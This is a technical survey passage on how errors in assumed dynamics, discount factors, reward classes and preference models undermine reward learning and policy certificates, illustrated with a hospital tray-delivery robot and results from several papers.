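Even with a correct model of the demonstrator, a learner that interprets demonstrations using the wrong dynamics or discount factor can infer the wrong reward. If the environment changes after the designers certify a policy, the learned reward may still be right even though the policy no longer achieves the return they certified.

### Reading demonstrations with the wrong model

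Whether a change to a reward affects behaviour depends on the environment, because the effect of shaping depends on the discount factor and expected rewards depend on the dynamics. A change that has no effect in the environment the learner assumes can therefore have a large effect in the real one.

Skalse and Abate prove one theorem about errors in the assumed discount factor (Theorem 4) and one about errors in the assumed dynamics (Theorem 5). For both optimal and Boltzmann-rational demonstrators, the theorems show that any error, however small, rules out a guarantee below 0.5 on the STARC distance, which is 1 for opposite rankings.

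Their example for the dynamics is a grid whose edges wrap around. The demonstrator's grid is slippery, so a move to the right goes right, up-right or down-right with equal probability, and the other moves slip in the same way. The learner assumes that moves never slip. One reward gives 1 for any step with a rightward component and −1 for any step with a leftward one. Another gives −1 for a step exactly to the right and 2 for each rightward diagonal, with the signs reversed for leftward steps. On the slippery grid, both give an average of 1 for choosing right, −1 for left and 0 for up or down, so they produce the same behaviour. Without slipping, the first reward favours going right and the second favours going left.

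The learner receives the same demonstrations in both cases, so it must give the same answer. The two rewards are at distance 1 in the environment it assumes, so its answer is at least 0.5 from one of them. It can achieve 0.5 only with a reward that ranks no policy above another. Any other answer is at least 0.71 from one of the two rewards, and 0.71 is the distance between unrelated rewards.

A much smaller error can do similar damage. Suppose the hospital's designers assume that 11% of trays spill in the hall, when the real rate is 10%. A reward of −100 for each tray that arrives upright through the hall and 900 for each one that spills averages 0.89 × (−100) + 0.11 × 900 = 10 under their assumption, so it fits the nurse's behaviour exactly. At the real spill rate, it averages 0, so a robot that trains on it in the real hospital takes the lounge and loses 3. If the designers assumed 10.1%,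 rewards of −1,000 and 9,000 would have the same effect.

An error in the discount factor does the same kind of harm. The lounge potential of 1,000 misled a robot that planned with γ = 0.89 instead of 0.9. A potential of x shifts the lounge's value by x times the error in γ. Designers are unlikely to get γ exactly right. Skalse and Abate note that published estimates of how people discount the future vary widely. In their longer paper, they add that people seem to discount hyperbolically, with a rate that falls as the delay grows, so no single γ describes them.

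In both hospital examples, a smaller error does the same harm only if the rewards are larger, so restricting the class of rewards, as Skalse and Abate suggest, can help. If the designers know that every delivery is worth between −20 and 20, an error of one percentage point in the hall's spill rate changes that route's value by at most 0.9 × 0.01 × 40 = 0.36. The hall is better by 3, so the robot still chooses it. But if a spill can scald a patient and the staff would score that at −500, the true reward falls outside the designers' limits.

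The theorems also describe only the worst case. Skalse and Abate cite experiments by Chan and colleagues (2021) in which wrong models of the demonstrator caused large errors in the inferred reward, but better models reduced the errors.

### Copying an expert from another environment

A learner that needs only a good policy can do better. *Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning under Transition Dynamics Mismatch* (Viano, Huang and colleagues, 2020) studies a method for finding the most random policy that visits each state as often as the expert did. The paper assumes that the reward depends only on the state, because the best action for reaching a given state may differ between environments.

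Let D be the largest mismatch between the expert's and the learner's dynamics, measured for each state and action as the sum of the absolute differences in probability. Compared with a learner whose expert acted in the learner's own environment, the loss is at most

γ × R_max × D / (1 − γ)²,

where R_max is the largest absolute reward. This loss shrinks to zero with the mismatch. It does not contradict Theorem 5, because it limits the loss in the policy's value and does not require the learner to recover the right reward.

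A three-state example from Viano and colleagues shows where the loss comes from. The expert takes a good action that leads to a bad state a fraction ε of the time. In the learner's environment this action never fails, so the learner takes the bad action a fraction ε of the time to match the expert's visits to the bad state. The resulting loss is γD/(1 − γ) when R_max is 1. Viano and colleagues call their general bound tight, but at γ = 0.9 it is ten times the loss in this example.

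Their robust method trains the policy against an opponent that takes control with probability 1 − α and makes the worst possible move. The opponent causes the failures, so the learner no longer has to choose actions that lead to failure. In the example, setting 1 − α to half of D removes the loss. In general, the robust method's theoretical bound is looser than the standard method's, so the support for it is mainly experimental.

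In tests on five grid environments, random jumps replaced between 0% and 20% of the expert's moves and between 0% and 10% of the learner's. The standard method got worse as the mismatch grew. The robust method's performance stayed close to that of a policy trained on the true reward, although it was sometimes slightly worse than the standard method's when the expert's environment had little noise. These comparisons used the best of four values of α for each environment. If 1 − α is too small, performance again falls in proportion to the mismatch, and if it is too large, the policy becomes overcautious.

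### How far a certified value can move

Suppose the reward is right and the policy is fixed, but the dynamics differ from those the certificate is based on. Let rewards lie between 0 and 1, and let δ be the largest total variation distance between the old and new dynamics over all states and actions. Total variation is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability. For a tray that either spills or doesn't, it is the size of the change in the spill rate.

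Imagine running the policy in both worlds from the same state. After one step, the two distributions over states share at least 1 − δ of their probability. Each later step preserves at least a fraction 1 − δ of what they still share, so after t steps they share at least (1 − δ)ᵗ. The expected rewards at that step can differ only through the unshared part, so they differ by at most 1 − (1 − δ)ᵗ. Discounting and adding up the steps gives

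value error ≤ 1/(1 − γ) − 1/(1 − γ(1 − δ)).

Lobel and Parr (2024) prove this bound in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* and show that it is exact. In their example, one world has a state that gives a reward of 1 at every step forever. In the other world, the process leaves that state with probability δ at each step and receives no reward afterward.

The older result, the simulation lemma, adds δ of error at every step. With δ = 0.01, its total for misplaced probability exceeds the maximum possible value of 100% after 100 steps.

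| Discount factor | Largest possible return | Older limit on the error | Exact limit on the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 9% of the largest return | 8.3% |
| 0.99 | 100 | 99% | 49.7% |

Both rows use δ = 0.01. At γ = 0.99, a certificate that a policy is worth at least 60 out of 100 therefore guarantees only about 10 after a one-point change in the dynamics. Designers who choose the best policy in a slightly wrong model face up to twice this error, because the model's estimates may be too low for the truly best policy and too high for the chosen one. At γ = 0.99, that limit is 99.5% of the largest return, so the bound is almost vacuous.

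Short tasks are much safer. The tray robot can spill a tray only once per trip, so a one-percentage-point rise in the spill rate lowers its expected reward by 0.09.

### Forecasting instead of assuming that nothing changes

If the environment keeps changing, the limit on the error grows with every episode. Chandak, Jordan and colleagues (2020) derive such a limit in *Towards Safe Policy Improvement for Non-Stationary MDPs* and conclude that it is too loose to use. With rewards between −1 and 1, γ = 0.99 and a total variation of 0.01 per episode, it allows a value to change by 198 after one episode. Values lie between −100 and 100, so the largest possible change is 200.

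They instead assume that a policy's performance follows a smooth curve over time. Suppose the hall has grown busier and its value has fallen steadily from 8 to 6 over a year. A bound that pools the year's trips approaches 7. If the trend continues, the hall will be worth 4.5 in nine months, less than the lounge's 5.

Their method, SPIN, forecasts the value as follows:

1. For each past episode, use importance weights to estimate what the new policy would have earned at that time.
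2. Fit a curve to these estimates, such as a sum of sine and cosine waves, and extend it to the future date.
3. Record how far each estimate lies from the curve. Flip the sign of each deviation with a coin toss and add the results back to the curve to make an alternative history.
4. Repeat the forecast for many such histories, and use their spread to calculate a confidence interval.

The sign-flipping procedure is called the wild bootstrap. Each episode happens only once, so the designers cannot observe its other possible outcomes. Flipping the signs creates plausible alternatives while preserving each episode's noise level. SPIN then applies a Seldonian test, replacing the current policy only if the lower bound on the new policy's forecast exceeds the upper bound on the current policy's.

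Chandak and colleagues tested SPIN on a simulated recommender system whose users' interests changed with the seasons. The table shows how often each method chose a policy worse than the existing one. The target was at most 5%.

| Method | No change | Slow change | Medium | Fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPIN | 0% | 4.7% | 6.4% | 6.6% |
| Safety test that assumes no change | 0% | 19.8% | 15.3% | 11.9% |
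| Forecast without a safety test | 9.4% | 37.6% | 40.2% | 38.6% |

The test that assumes no change failed most often when change was slow. Fast change makes past returns vary so much that the test rarely approves a new policy, whereas under slow change the returns vary less and the test approves policies based on an outdated average. SPIN improved on the existing policy by more than this test did whenever the environment was changing, but by less when it wasn't. In a diabetes simulator where patients' sensitivity to insulin drifted, SPIN's failure rate stayed near the target even though the drift did not fit the assumed curve exactly.

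SPIN's error rate exceeded 5% in some cases. This is consistent with its theory, which guarantees the intervals' stated coverage only as the number of episodes approaches infinity. The theory also assumes that the chosen family of curves contains the real trend, that performance never jumps, and that the policy's own actions do not drive the change. Damage to the robot or the sudden closure of the hall would cause such a jump. Designers can check how well the curve fits past data, but a good fit can't rule out a future break.

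### Certificates for every environment within a distance

Another approach certifies a policy for a set of environments. *Distributionally Robust PAC-Bayesian Control* (Herceg and Antunes, 2026) does this for controllers of physical systems. A PAC-Bayes bound applies to a controller drawn at random from a distribution Q, which the designers may choose after seeing the data. The bound adds a penalty for how far Q is from a distribution P that they fixed before seeing the data.

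Herceg and Antunes let the disturbances that push the system around, such as gusts of wind, differ between training and deployment. They measure the shift by the Wasserstein distance, the smallest average distance by which we would have to move the training disturbances to turn their distribution into the new one. If changing a disturbance by one unit changes the controller's loss by at most L, then a shift of ρ raises the average loss by at most ρL. With probability at least 1 − δ over the n training samples, for every distribution within ρ,

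average loss ≤ average training loss + ρ × average L + √(2σ²(KL(Q‖P) + ln(n/δ)) / (n − 1)),

where δ is now the permitted failure probability, all averages are over controllers drawn from Q, and σ² reflects how much the loss varies with the disturbances.

This bound differs from the chi-squared bound for shift that the policy causes in two ways. The Wasserstein distance can stay small even if deployment brings disturbances that never occurred in training, whereas the chi-squared divergence would be infinite. The penalty also depends on the controller, so minimising the bound favours controllers that are less sensitive to disturbances.

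In a simulation of a simple moving object, the ordinary bound was too low for the shifted disturbances at every sample size, while the robust bound with ρ = 0.08 held. The robust controller also had a lower loss. A typical training disturbance over a whole run had a length of about 0.09, so ρ allowed for a substantial shift. But the researchers chose a test shift within ρ, so the experiment does not show how to choose ρ. Their explicit method for linear systems also assumes that designers know the system's equations exactly, and the researchers leave errors in those equations to future work.

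Qian, Storkey and He (2026), in *Rationality Measurement and Theory for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, allow the dynamics to differ between training and deployment. An agent's losses can differ between the two settings, and they bound the part of this gap caused by the change in environment. The bound is a multiple of the Wasserstein distance between the two dynamics, plus a term for different starting states. The multiple grows with the square of the number of steps, so doubling the length of a task quadruples the dynamics term for the same shift. Because they treat the deployment environment as unknown, the theory explains why shift is harmful, but designers can't use it to calculate a value for the bound.

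### Planning in a learned world model

A world model is a learned approximation of an environment's dynamics that a system can use to plan or train without acting in the real environment. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) calls a model exploitable if it ranks one policy above another that performs better in the real environment. The main theorem states that if the available policies include every small variation on some policy, any imperfect model is exploitable unless it ranks all the policies correctly or gives them all the same value.

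The proof uses small changes to a policy. If the change that raises value fastest in the model points in a different direction from the one that raises it fastest in reality, some small change raises one value and lowers the other. If the two directions always match, the model and reality rank all policies the same way. Restricting the search to nearly optimal policies does not help, because the theorem applies to that set too.

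Taken alone, this result is less worrying than it sounds, since it counts reversals of any size. A second theorem counts only cases in which both the model's preference and the opposite real preference exceed a tolerance ε. If a model overrates one policy relative to another by this much, its two value errors add up to more than 2ε, so at least one of them exceeds ε. Lobel and Parr's formula therefore gives the longest safe planning horizon, where the horizon is 1/(1 − γ) and rewards lie between 0 and 1:

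H = ½[1 + ε + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)].

With a total variation δ of 0.01 and a tolerance of 1, the safe horizon H is 11 steps, which corresponds to a discount factor of about 0.91. Making the model four times as accurate extends H only to 21 steps. Beyond this horizon, low prediction error at each step does not rule out a large mistake about which policy is better.

### Who can supply the distance?

Every bound on the effect of a mismatch depends on the size of the mismatch. Designers can measure the current mismatch, but this takes a lot of data. To estimate a spill rate near 10% to within one percentage point with 95% confidence, they need about 3,500 trips, or 70 days at 50 trips a day. In a task with 100 states and four actions, estimating outcome rates this precisely for every state-action pair would take about 1.4 million observations, even if each pair had only two possible outcomes. Designers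 can certify one fixed policy with data on only the states and actions it produces, but to trust a search over all policies they also need data on the rest, including dangerous actions that nobody wants to try.

Nobody can measure the distance to a future environment. SPIN replaces that distance with the assumption that past trends will continue, but someone still has to judge whether a sudden break is likely. Sometimes a person who controls the environment can promise to limit changes, as when a building manager agrees not to resurface the hall without notice. But no doctor can promise that a patient's sensitivity to insulin will stay within a given range.

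Designers can also state the certificate as a condition that staff can monitor. The hall is worth at least 7 as long as no more than 21% of trays spill, so the robot can count its spills and stop relying on the certificate when the rate gets too close to 21%. This detects only the changes the designers thought to monitor. For example, the spill count stays the same if the hall becomes crowded and the robot starts blocking stretchers.

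## True rewards outside the assumed class

A certificate can fail even if the environment never changes, because the true reward may lie outside the class the learner searches. This violates realizability, which some methods also assume for value functions. A posterior assigns no probability to rewards outside the class, and feature matching ignores anything the features leave out. With more data, the estimate converges to some other reward. Importance weighting does not require the learner to assume such a class.

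### A missing feature

Suppose the designers record whether a route has carpet, which might slow the robot's wheels, but not whether people are sleeping along it. The staff don't care about carpet, but they don't want the robot to wake patients. In the old building, the lounge is the only route with carpet and the only one with sleeping patients. A nurse with β = 1 still prefers the hall by 3, and the learner can explain this only as a dislike of carpet.

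The robot then moves to a new wing, where it can take a tiled corridor past sleeping patients or an empty carpeted passage. The passage is better by 3 under the true reward, but the corridor is better by 3 under the learned one, so the robot takes the corridor.

The reported loss bound still falls as demonstrations accumulate. Suppose the designers' prior for the effect of carpet is uniform between a bonus of 5 and a penalty of 5, and everything else is known. The true loss is 3 throughout, but the 0.95-VaR of taking the corridor falls from 4.5 before any demonstrations to 1.2 after the nurse takes the hall once and 0 after the nurse takes it twice. By 1,000 trips, the 95% credible interval for the carpet penalty has narrowed to about 2.7 to 3.3.

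A missing feature can also do harm even when the building stays the same. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term hidden context for anything that affects people's judgements but is not an input to the reward model. In its example, the developers of a college admissions chatbot ask users whether they want to read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Most users have high incomes and would rather read something else. If 80% of users lose 1 from seeing the information and 20% gain 20, showing it is better by 3.2 on average. But 80% prefer the answer without it, so a Bradley–Terry model gives that answer a higher reward, by ln 4, or about 1.4.

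Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that if people compare every pair of options equally often, the fitted reward ranks options by Borda count, the average probability that people prefer an option to each of the others. This ranking matches the ranking by average utility if hidden context only adds noise with the same distribution to every option, but not in general. They also prove that no deterministic algorithm can always recover the average-utility ranking from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data.

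### Preferences that no single reward represents

Three nurses rank the hall, tunnel and lounge routes. One puts them in that order, another prefers the tunnel, then the lounge, then the hall, and the third prefers the lounge, then the hall, then the tunnel. By two votes to one, the hall beats the tunnel, the tunnel beats the lounge, and the lounge beats the hall. A Bradley–Terry model fitted to these votes gives all three routes the same reward, so it predicts an even split for every pair.

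Routes can have equal fitted rewards without being equally good. Suppose the first nurse values the hall at 10, the tunnel at 1 and the lounge at 0, while the others value their first, second and third choices at 2, 1 and 0. The hall then has an average value of 3.7 and the other two routes each average 1, even though the votes are the same.

Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, gives the exact condition for a reward to represent people's preferences under the Bradley–Terry model. If people prefer one option to another with probability p, the log odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), equal the difference between the two options' rewards. These differences cancel around any loop of comparisons, so a reward can represent the preferences exactly only if the log odds sum to zero around every loop. For the three nurses, they sum to 3 ln 2, or about 2.1, so no reward represents their preferences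 exactly.

The fitted model can also rank options wrongly when the majorities contain no cycle. In one of Xing's examples, A is truly better than B and B is better than C. People prefer A to B 60% of the time, A to C 60% of the time and B to C 88% of the time. The majority is right about every pair, but a model fitted to equal numbers of each comparison ranks B first. It ranks options by their average win rate, or Borda count, which is 64% for B and 60% for A. Xing attributes such patterns to limited attention. A large difference that takes effort to notice can produce the same nearly even split as a small difference that everyone sees.

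The result also depends on which pairs people compare. If four comparisons in five are between A and B, the fitted reward ranks A first under the same preferences. In *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) prove the general rule that, with unlimited data, the fitted reward is the one whose predicted preferences have the smallest average KL divergence from the real ones, with each pair weighted by how often it appears in the data.

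A small sampling error therefore means only that the learned reward is close to the best-fitting one. In a simulation, Pukdee and colleagues altered people's preferences so that no reward could represent them, but kept the best-fitting reward the same. With 131,072 comparisons, the RMS error in the learned reward was 0.07, no worse than the 0.10 for the unaltered preferences. But the predicted probabilities were off by an average of 6.6 percentage points, compared with 2.8 for the unaltered preferences.

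*Mind the Gap* (2026) proves guarantees that allow for this by including an approximation-error term. *The Covariate-Assisted Bayesian Intransitive Bradley-Terry Model via Combinatorial Hodge Theory* (2026) instead estimates the cyclic part of the preferences separately from each option's overall strength. This model describes the nurses' votes better, but the designers still have to decide which route the robot should take.

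### Populations with conflicting aims

In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) study how much a population can lose when developers fit one reward to everybody. They assume that each user's choices follow a Bradley–Terry model with personal utilities between 0 and 1, multiplied by β. They describe the fitted reward as the utility of a "mythical" user. A method's distortion is the worst-case ratio, over populations, of the best achievable average utility to the average utility the method achieves.

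If each user makes one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(β/2) × (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β)),

however many users take part. At β = 5 this is about 2.5, so the best possible guarantee is 39% of the achievable average utility. The minimum rises with β because nearly certain votes reveal little about how much each user cares.

The usual method of fitting one reward and maximising it has a distortion of at least about β when β is large, which is twice the minimum. If the policy also has to stay close to the original model, the distortion can grow exponentially with β. Nash learning from human feedback achieves the minimum in both settings without fitting a reward. It looks for a random mix of responses that no other permitted mix beats in more than half of comparisons. For the three nurses, that mix uses each route a third of the time.

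Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, use information developers often have about each user, such as account settings, to achieve the same distortion bound for many overlapping groups at once. The worst case doesn't improve if group membership doesn't help predict preferences. But if nearly everyone in a group has the same favourite response and the policy is allowed to choose it, the group's distortion approaches 1. In a test with people's ratings of four coffees and simulated comparisons, the worst-off group's distortion averaged 1.08, compared with 1.28 for Nash learning.

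These results use average utility as the target, which is one of several options. Liu and colleagues also list subgroup utilities, personalised utilities and robust aggregates, and ask when sparse, conflicting comparisons can identify any of them. A bound on the distance to a population's "true reward" has no meaning until the designers choose which of these targets to use.

Pairwise data may not reveal that a population is divided. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) reports a proof that comparisons of two responses cannot identify the mix of preferences among annotators, and that rankings of three or more are necessary. For example, if half of the nurses rank the routes hall, tunnel, lounge and the other half rank them in reverse, every pair splits evenly, just as it would if every nurse answered at random. Full rankings would distinguish the two cases, because the divided nurses always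 put the tunnel in the middle.

### When every value function is in the class

Even exact realizability can be insufficient for evaluating a policy. Importance weighting becomes impractical for long tasks, so many methods fit a value function instead. They estimate the values at the last step by regression, then work backwards, using each step's estimates as targets for the step before. If the values are linear in d features, we might expect the amount of data needed to depend mainly on d.

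*What are the Statistical Limits of Offline RL with Linear Function Approximation?* (Wang, Foster and Kakade, 2020) proves that there are tasks with H steps where any offline RL algorithm needs on the order of (d/2)^H samples, even though every policy's value function is exactly linear and the log covers all d features as evenly as possible.

Take d = 8. Each step has four ordinary states and one special state, and there are two actions. The log contains every action in every ordinary state equally often but never includes a special state. The mechanism has three parts:

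- The feature vector of a special state is half the sum of four ordinary feature vectors. Values are linear, so if the four ordinary values are equal, the special state is worth twice as much as each of them.
- From any ordinary state, one action leads to the next step's special state. The value of that action is therefore twice the ordinary value at the next step.
- At the last step, an ordinary state pays 1 or −1, with an average that is either 0 or very slightly above it.

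The value doubles at every step backwards. Over 20 steps, an average reward of one in a million at the end becomes a value of about 1 at the start. To tell whether the policy's value is 0 or 1, the designers have to distinguish a fair coin from one with a bias of one in a million, which takes on the order of 4²⁰, or a trillion, samples. The special states' own rewards would distinguish the two cases, but the log does not contain them. Backward regression is unbiased here, but its sampling error doubles at every step.

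The log in this example covers the features but not the states that the policy visits. Foster, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2021), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, therefore assume much stronger coverage, in which no state-action pair is more than 16 times as likely under any policy, at any step, as it is in the log. The learner also has only two candidate value functions, and every policy's value function is one of them. Even so, the number of samples needed to find a good policy can be on the order of the cube root of the number of states. If the robot's state were an image of 1,000 black-and-white pixels, that cube root would be about 10¹⁰⁰.

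The difficulty comes from what Foster and colleagues call over-coverage, where the log includes states that no policy can reach, which create misleading correlations with the states that matter. A log collected by real policies cannot contain unreachable states, but it can overrepresent states that are rare at other steps. The number of samples must then grow either with a power of the number of states or exponentially with the coverage ratio or the horizon.

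Wang and colleagues describe two ways to avoid this problem. The logged data can be close to what the evaluation policy would produce, or the function class can satisfy completeness, which is a stronger condition than realizability. The backup of a function f is the expected immediate reward plus the discounted value that f predicts for the next state. Completeness requires the backup of every function in the class to be in the class too. The linear MDPs assumed for CATY-IRL satisfy this condition.

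Zanette (2023), in *When is Realizability Sufficient for Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning?*, shows that there is a middle ground. For each candidate, compare the distance from its backup to the nearest function in the class with the distance from its backup to the candidate itself. Let κ be the largest ratio of the first distance to the second. (Zanette writes β, which here already means the demonstrator's reliability.) For a finite class of |F| functions that includes the policy's value function, the error in the policy's value is, up to constants, at most

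1/(1 − γ) × 1/(1 − κ) × √(C ln(|F|/δ) / n),

where C measures how poorly the log covers the policy. With κ = 0 the class is complete. With κ = 0.7 the bound is 3.3 times as large, so the designers need 11 times as much data for the same accuracy. As κ approaches 1, the bound becomes infinite, and at κ = 1 several functions may satisfy the equations that these methods solve.

### Narrow and wide classes

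Designers who worry about a missing feature can add more features, but a wider class makes the reward harder to identify. In the carpet example, they could add an effect for passing sleeping patients, with the same prior between a bonus of 5 and a penalty of 5. The class would then contain the true reward, but carpet and patients always occur together in the old building, so even unlimited demonstrations show only that the two penalties add up to 3. In the new wing, the 0.95-VaR is 6.3 for both routes. This bound is correct, unlike the precise one from the narrow class, but it doesn't help the robot choose a route.

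Pukdee and colleagues' error bound for comparisons has the same trade-off. It is proportional to the complexity of the class divided by a quantity they call connectivity. Connectivity measures how much the two hardest-to-distinguish rewards in the class differ on the pairs in the data, relative to how much they differ on the options that matter. Adding rewards to the class can lower connectivity but never raise it. In the carpet example it falls to zero, because a reward that penalises only carpet and one that penalises only waking patients give the same predictions for the old building.

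Widening a class of value functions may not reduce misspecification. To stay complete, the class must also represent the Bellman backup of each function added, so adding a single function can make a complete class incomplete.

### Detecting a wrong class

The usual check is held-out likelihood, the probability that the fitted model assigns to judgements it was not trained on. A low value could just mean that people are inconsistent, so designers have to compare it with the likelihood under a more flexible model. For the three nurses, the Bradley–Terry model's log-likelihood is 0.08 bits per comparison lower than that of their true voting rates, a gap that could be detected with a few hundred votes.

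Xing looked for cycles in votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two language models. Dropping ties and rarely compared pairs left 15,001 votes on 74 pairs of 32 models. The part of the log odds that no reward could represent made up 4.2% of their total squared size, compared with the 2.5% expected from sampling noise alone (p = 0.008). This rejects the hypothesis that one score per model explains the votes, although counting ties as half a win for each side raised p to 0.06. The cycles may come from combining different users and prompts, so they are not direct evidence of limited attention.

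The misfit was small, roughly 0.0013 bits per comparison after correcting for noise, but a small misfit doesn't guarantee a correct ranking. We can shrink the log odds in Xing's three-option example until people prefer A to B and A to C 51% of the time, and B to C 56% of the time. The misfit is then also about 0.0013 bits, and the model still ranks B first.

Some violations do not affect the fit. If judges give every concise answer a fixed bonus, the log odds still sum to zero around every loop, and the model fits perfectly with the bonus as part of the reward. Xing proves that, if such tendencies can differ from pair to pair, any reward is consistent with any set of comparisons. Similarly, new trips in the old building could never reveal the carpet error, because the model predicts them as well as the true reward does. To detect the error, the designers would need trips on which carpet and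 sleeping patients occur separately.

Response times might help to separate close calls from differences that people failed to notice. Xing analysed an experiment in which 25 people made 31,854 judgements about which of two bars was closer to a target angle. A single choice contained almost no information about the size of the difference, but response times fell from 2.2 seconds for ties to 1.4 seconds for the largest differences. However, the experiment tested perception rather than preferences.

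Siththaranjan and colleagues look for hidden context by fitting a distribution of scores to each response instead of a single score. They calculate r², the share of the variation in scores that the responses explain. r² was 0.89 on data where people judged only helpfulness and 0.77 where they judged only harmlessness. Mixing the two without labels lowered it to 0.53. But no fixed threshold separates mixed from unmixed data, since another version of the method gave 0.53 for harmlessness alone.

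The distributions also help in choosing responses. On prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers, a standard reward model trained on the mixed data scored the harmful answer higher 25% of the time. Scoring each answer by the 1st percentile of its distribution reduced this to 13%, while accuracy on helpfulness fell only from 68% to 66%.

For value functions, the natural check is the residual, which is the difference between the value predicted for a state and the sum of the reward received and the discounted value predicted for the next state. Even the correct function leaves large residuals when outcomes are random. For example, if a delivery pays 11 with probability 0.9 and 1 with probability 0.1, it is worth 10 on average, but the average squared residual is 0.9 × 1² + 0.1 × 9² = 9. Subtracting a constant for this noise is not enough, because part of the noise comes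 from variation in the candidate function's predictions for the next state. The test is therefore biased towards functions whose predictions vary little, and may reject the true one.

Zanette notes that without completeness, nobody can accurately estimate the error that remains after removing this noise. In a simulator, designers can avoid the problem by drawing two independent next states from the same state and action, but hospital logs rarely contain such pairs.

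## Testing the new policy with fresh human judgements

Reward learning and off-policy evaluation both use data from other people or policies to predict how a new policy will perform. Designers can instead run the new policy, ask people to judge the results, and use those judgements to bound how often it fails.

### Counting failures

Suppose the tray robot makes 300 trips under its new policy and the ward staff judge every trip acceptable. If the true failure rate were p, the chance of seeing no failures would be (1 − p)³⁰⁰, which is 5% when p is 0.99%. The failure rate is therefore below about 1%, with 95% confidence. A single failure in the 300 trips would raise this limit to about 1.6%.

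This calculation doesn't use the learned reward, so it doesn't require the true reward to belong to an assumed class, a model of the nurse's mistakes, or reward data that cover what the new policy does. It also doesn't require knowing the dynamics, because the trips take place in the real hospital. If the robot has learned to avoid carpet instead of sleeping patients, the staff will notice when it wakes people in the new wing.

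But they will notice only if some of the test trips are in that wing. The trips have to be a random sample of those the robot will make in use, and the policy has to stay the same afterwards. The designers also need a safe way to run the trials and judges who recognise failures. If the judges miss half of all failures, 300 trips with no reported failures limit the rate of noticeable failures to 1%, but the true failure rate only to about 2%.

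The result also doesn't bound policy loss, because a robot that almost never fails can still be much slower than one following the best policy. If the staff score each trip from 0 to 1 instead of passing or failing it, Hoeffding's inequality gives a lower bound on the average score, but after 300 trips that bound is 0.07 below the observed average.

Standard benchmarks may not represent the work a system will do. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six language models on tasks from the work of the research group Epoch AI. None met the group's standard for employees, not even the two that lead its index of AI capabilities.

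### Collecting the trials safely

People can read a language model's answers before anyone acts on them, but a robot has to act before people can judge what it does. Software agents pose the same problem, since they can delete files or send messages. Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents*, avoid live trials by letting the new agent act in a simulator learned from old logs. They again have to assume that the learned dynamics are right, and they note that simulator errors may still build up from step to step.

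Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Policy Control*, instead start from a reference policy whose risk is already acceptable and limit how far the new policy may depart from it. The regulated policy gives each action a probability proportional to

min(new policy's probability, cap × reference policy's probability).

If the reference policy takes the hall on 20% of trips and the new one on 90%, a cap of 4.5 leaves the new policy unchanged. A cap of 1 lowers the 90% to 67%, and a cap of 0.125 reproduces the reference policy. An action the reference policy never takes has zero probability under any cap.

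The designers choose the cap using a log of trips taken under the reference policy, each marked as safe or as a violation. For a given cap, they reweight the trips to match the regulated policy and add one imaginary trip that is a violation and has the largest possible weight. This trip stands for the next real one, whose outcome is not yet known. They start with the smallest cap, raise it gradually, and stop before the weighted violation rate exceeds their tolerance.

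Suppose the robot blocks a stretcher on 4% of hall trips and 1% of lounge trips, and the hospital tolerates 3%. The new policy would block one on 3.7% of trips. Designers who knew these rates could let the robot take the hall 67% of the time. The imaginary violation reduces this to 57% with a log of 1,000 trips that matches the rates exactly, and to 66% with a log of 10,000.

It would be simpler to estimate the risk of many candidate policies from the log and pick the boldest one that looks safe. But this favours candidates whose risk the log happens to understate. Prinster and colleagues' theorem allows for the fact that the cap depends on the log. If a violation counts as 1, a safe trip as 0 and the tolerance α is below one half, then

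expected violation rate ≤ α + (1 − α)s,

where s is the average relative change in the cap when one record in the data is swapped for another. With α = 3% and s = 1%, the limit is about 4%.

The expected failure rate is an average over the logs the designers might have collected, as well as over trips. If half of all logs led to a policy that fails 10% of the time and the other half to one that never fails, the expected rate would be 5%, but a claim that the chosen policy fails at most 5% of the time would be wrong for half of the logs. The 300-trip test gives a high-probability guarantee, which limits how often such a claim is wrong. An expected-risk guarantee also limits this, but more weakly. If the expected rate is at most 5%, no more than one log in ten can lead to a rate of 50% or higher. To use an expected-risk guarantee to show with 95% confidence that the rate is at most 5%, the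 designers would have to limit the expected rate to 0.25%.

Prinster and colleagues ran three main experiments. One used a companion method that sets a threshold instead of regulating a policy. It removed doubtful claims from a language model's answers to medical questions. The average share of false claims stayed at or below every target, and the method kept at least as many true claims as the alternatives, including one whose high-probability guarantee required it to be more cautious.

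The other two experiments tested the policy method. In one, a program chose which records to add to its training data, and the method held violations of an artificial constraint to the 20% target on three datasets. In the other, a small language model proposed sequences for a synthetic problem that resembles protein design. Without regulation, more than 80% of its proposals soon broke the rules. When the tolerance for violations was above 60%, the regulated model found slightly better sequences than the unregulated one, probably because it wasted fewer attempts.

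The theorem assumes exact weights, but these experiments approximate them because exact weights are impractical to compute over many rounds. The theorem also assumes that the situations the policy faces do not change. The weights rely on the violations marked in the log, so the method needs competent judges as much as the 300-trip test does.

### Using fewer human labels

Automated judges are much cheaper than people. RAND, a US research organisation, found that its best automated judge did about as well as a small pilot group of non-experts and cost several orders of magnitude less. A few human labels can correct the acceptance rate that such a judge reports. Suppose an automated judge accepts 98% of 10,000 answers from a new language model. People check a random 300 of those answers, and their acceptance rate is 3 percentage points lower than the judge's on the same 300. The corrected estimate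 is that people would accept 95% of the 10,000 answers.

Often, however, the only human labels are for an older model's answers, on which the automated judge may make different errors. In *OTROPE*, Xiang, Zhang and Cai (2026) therefore give more weight to old answers that resemble new ones. A separate model turns each prompt and answer into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that similar texts lie close together. The method then finds the weights that minimise the Wasserstein distance between the weighted old answers and the new ones. In its simplest form, it corrects each new answer's score by the judge's error on the most similar old answer.

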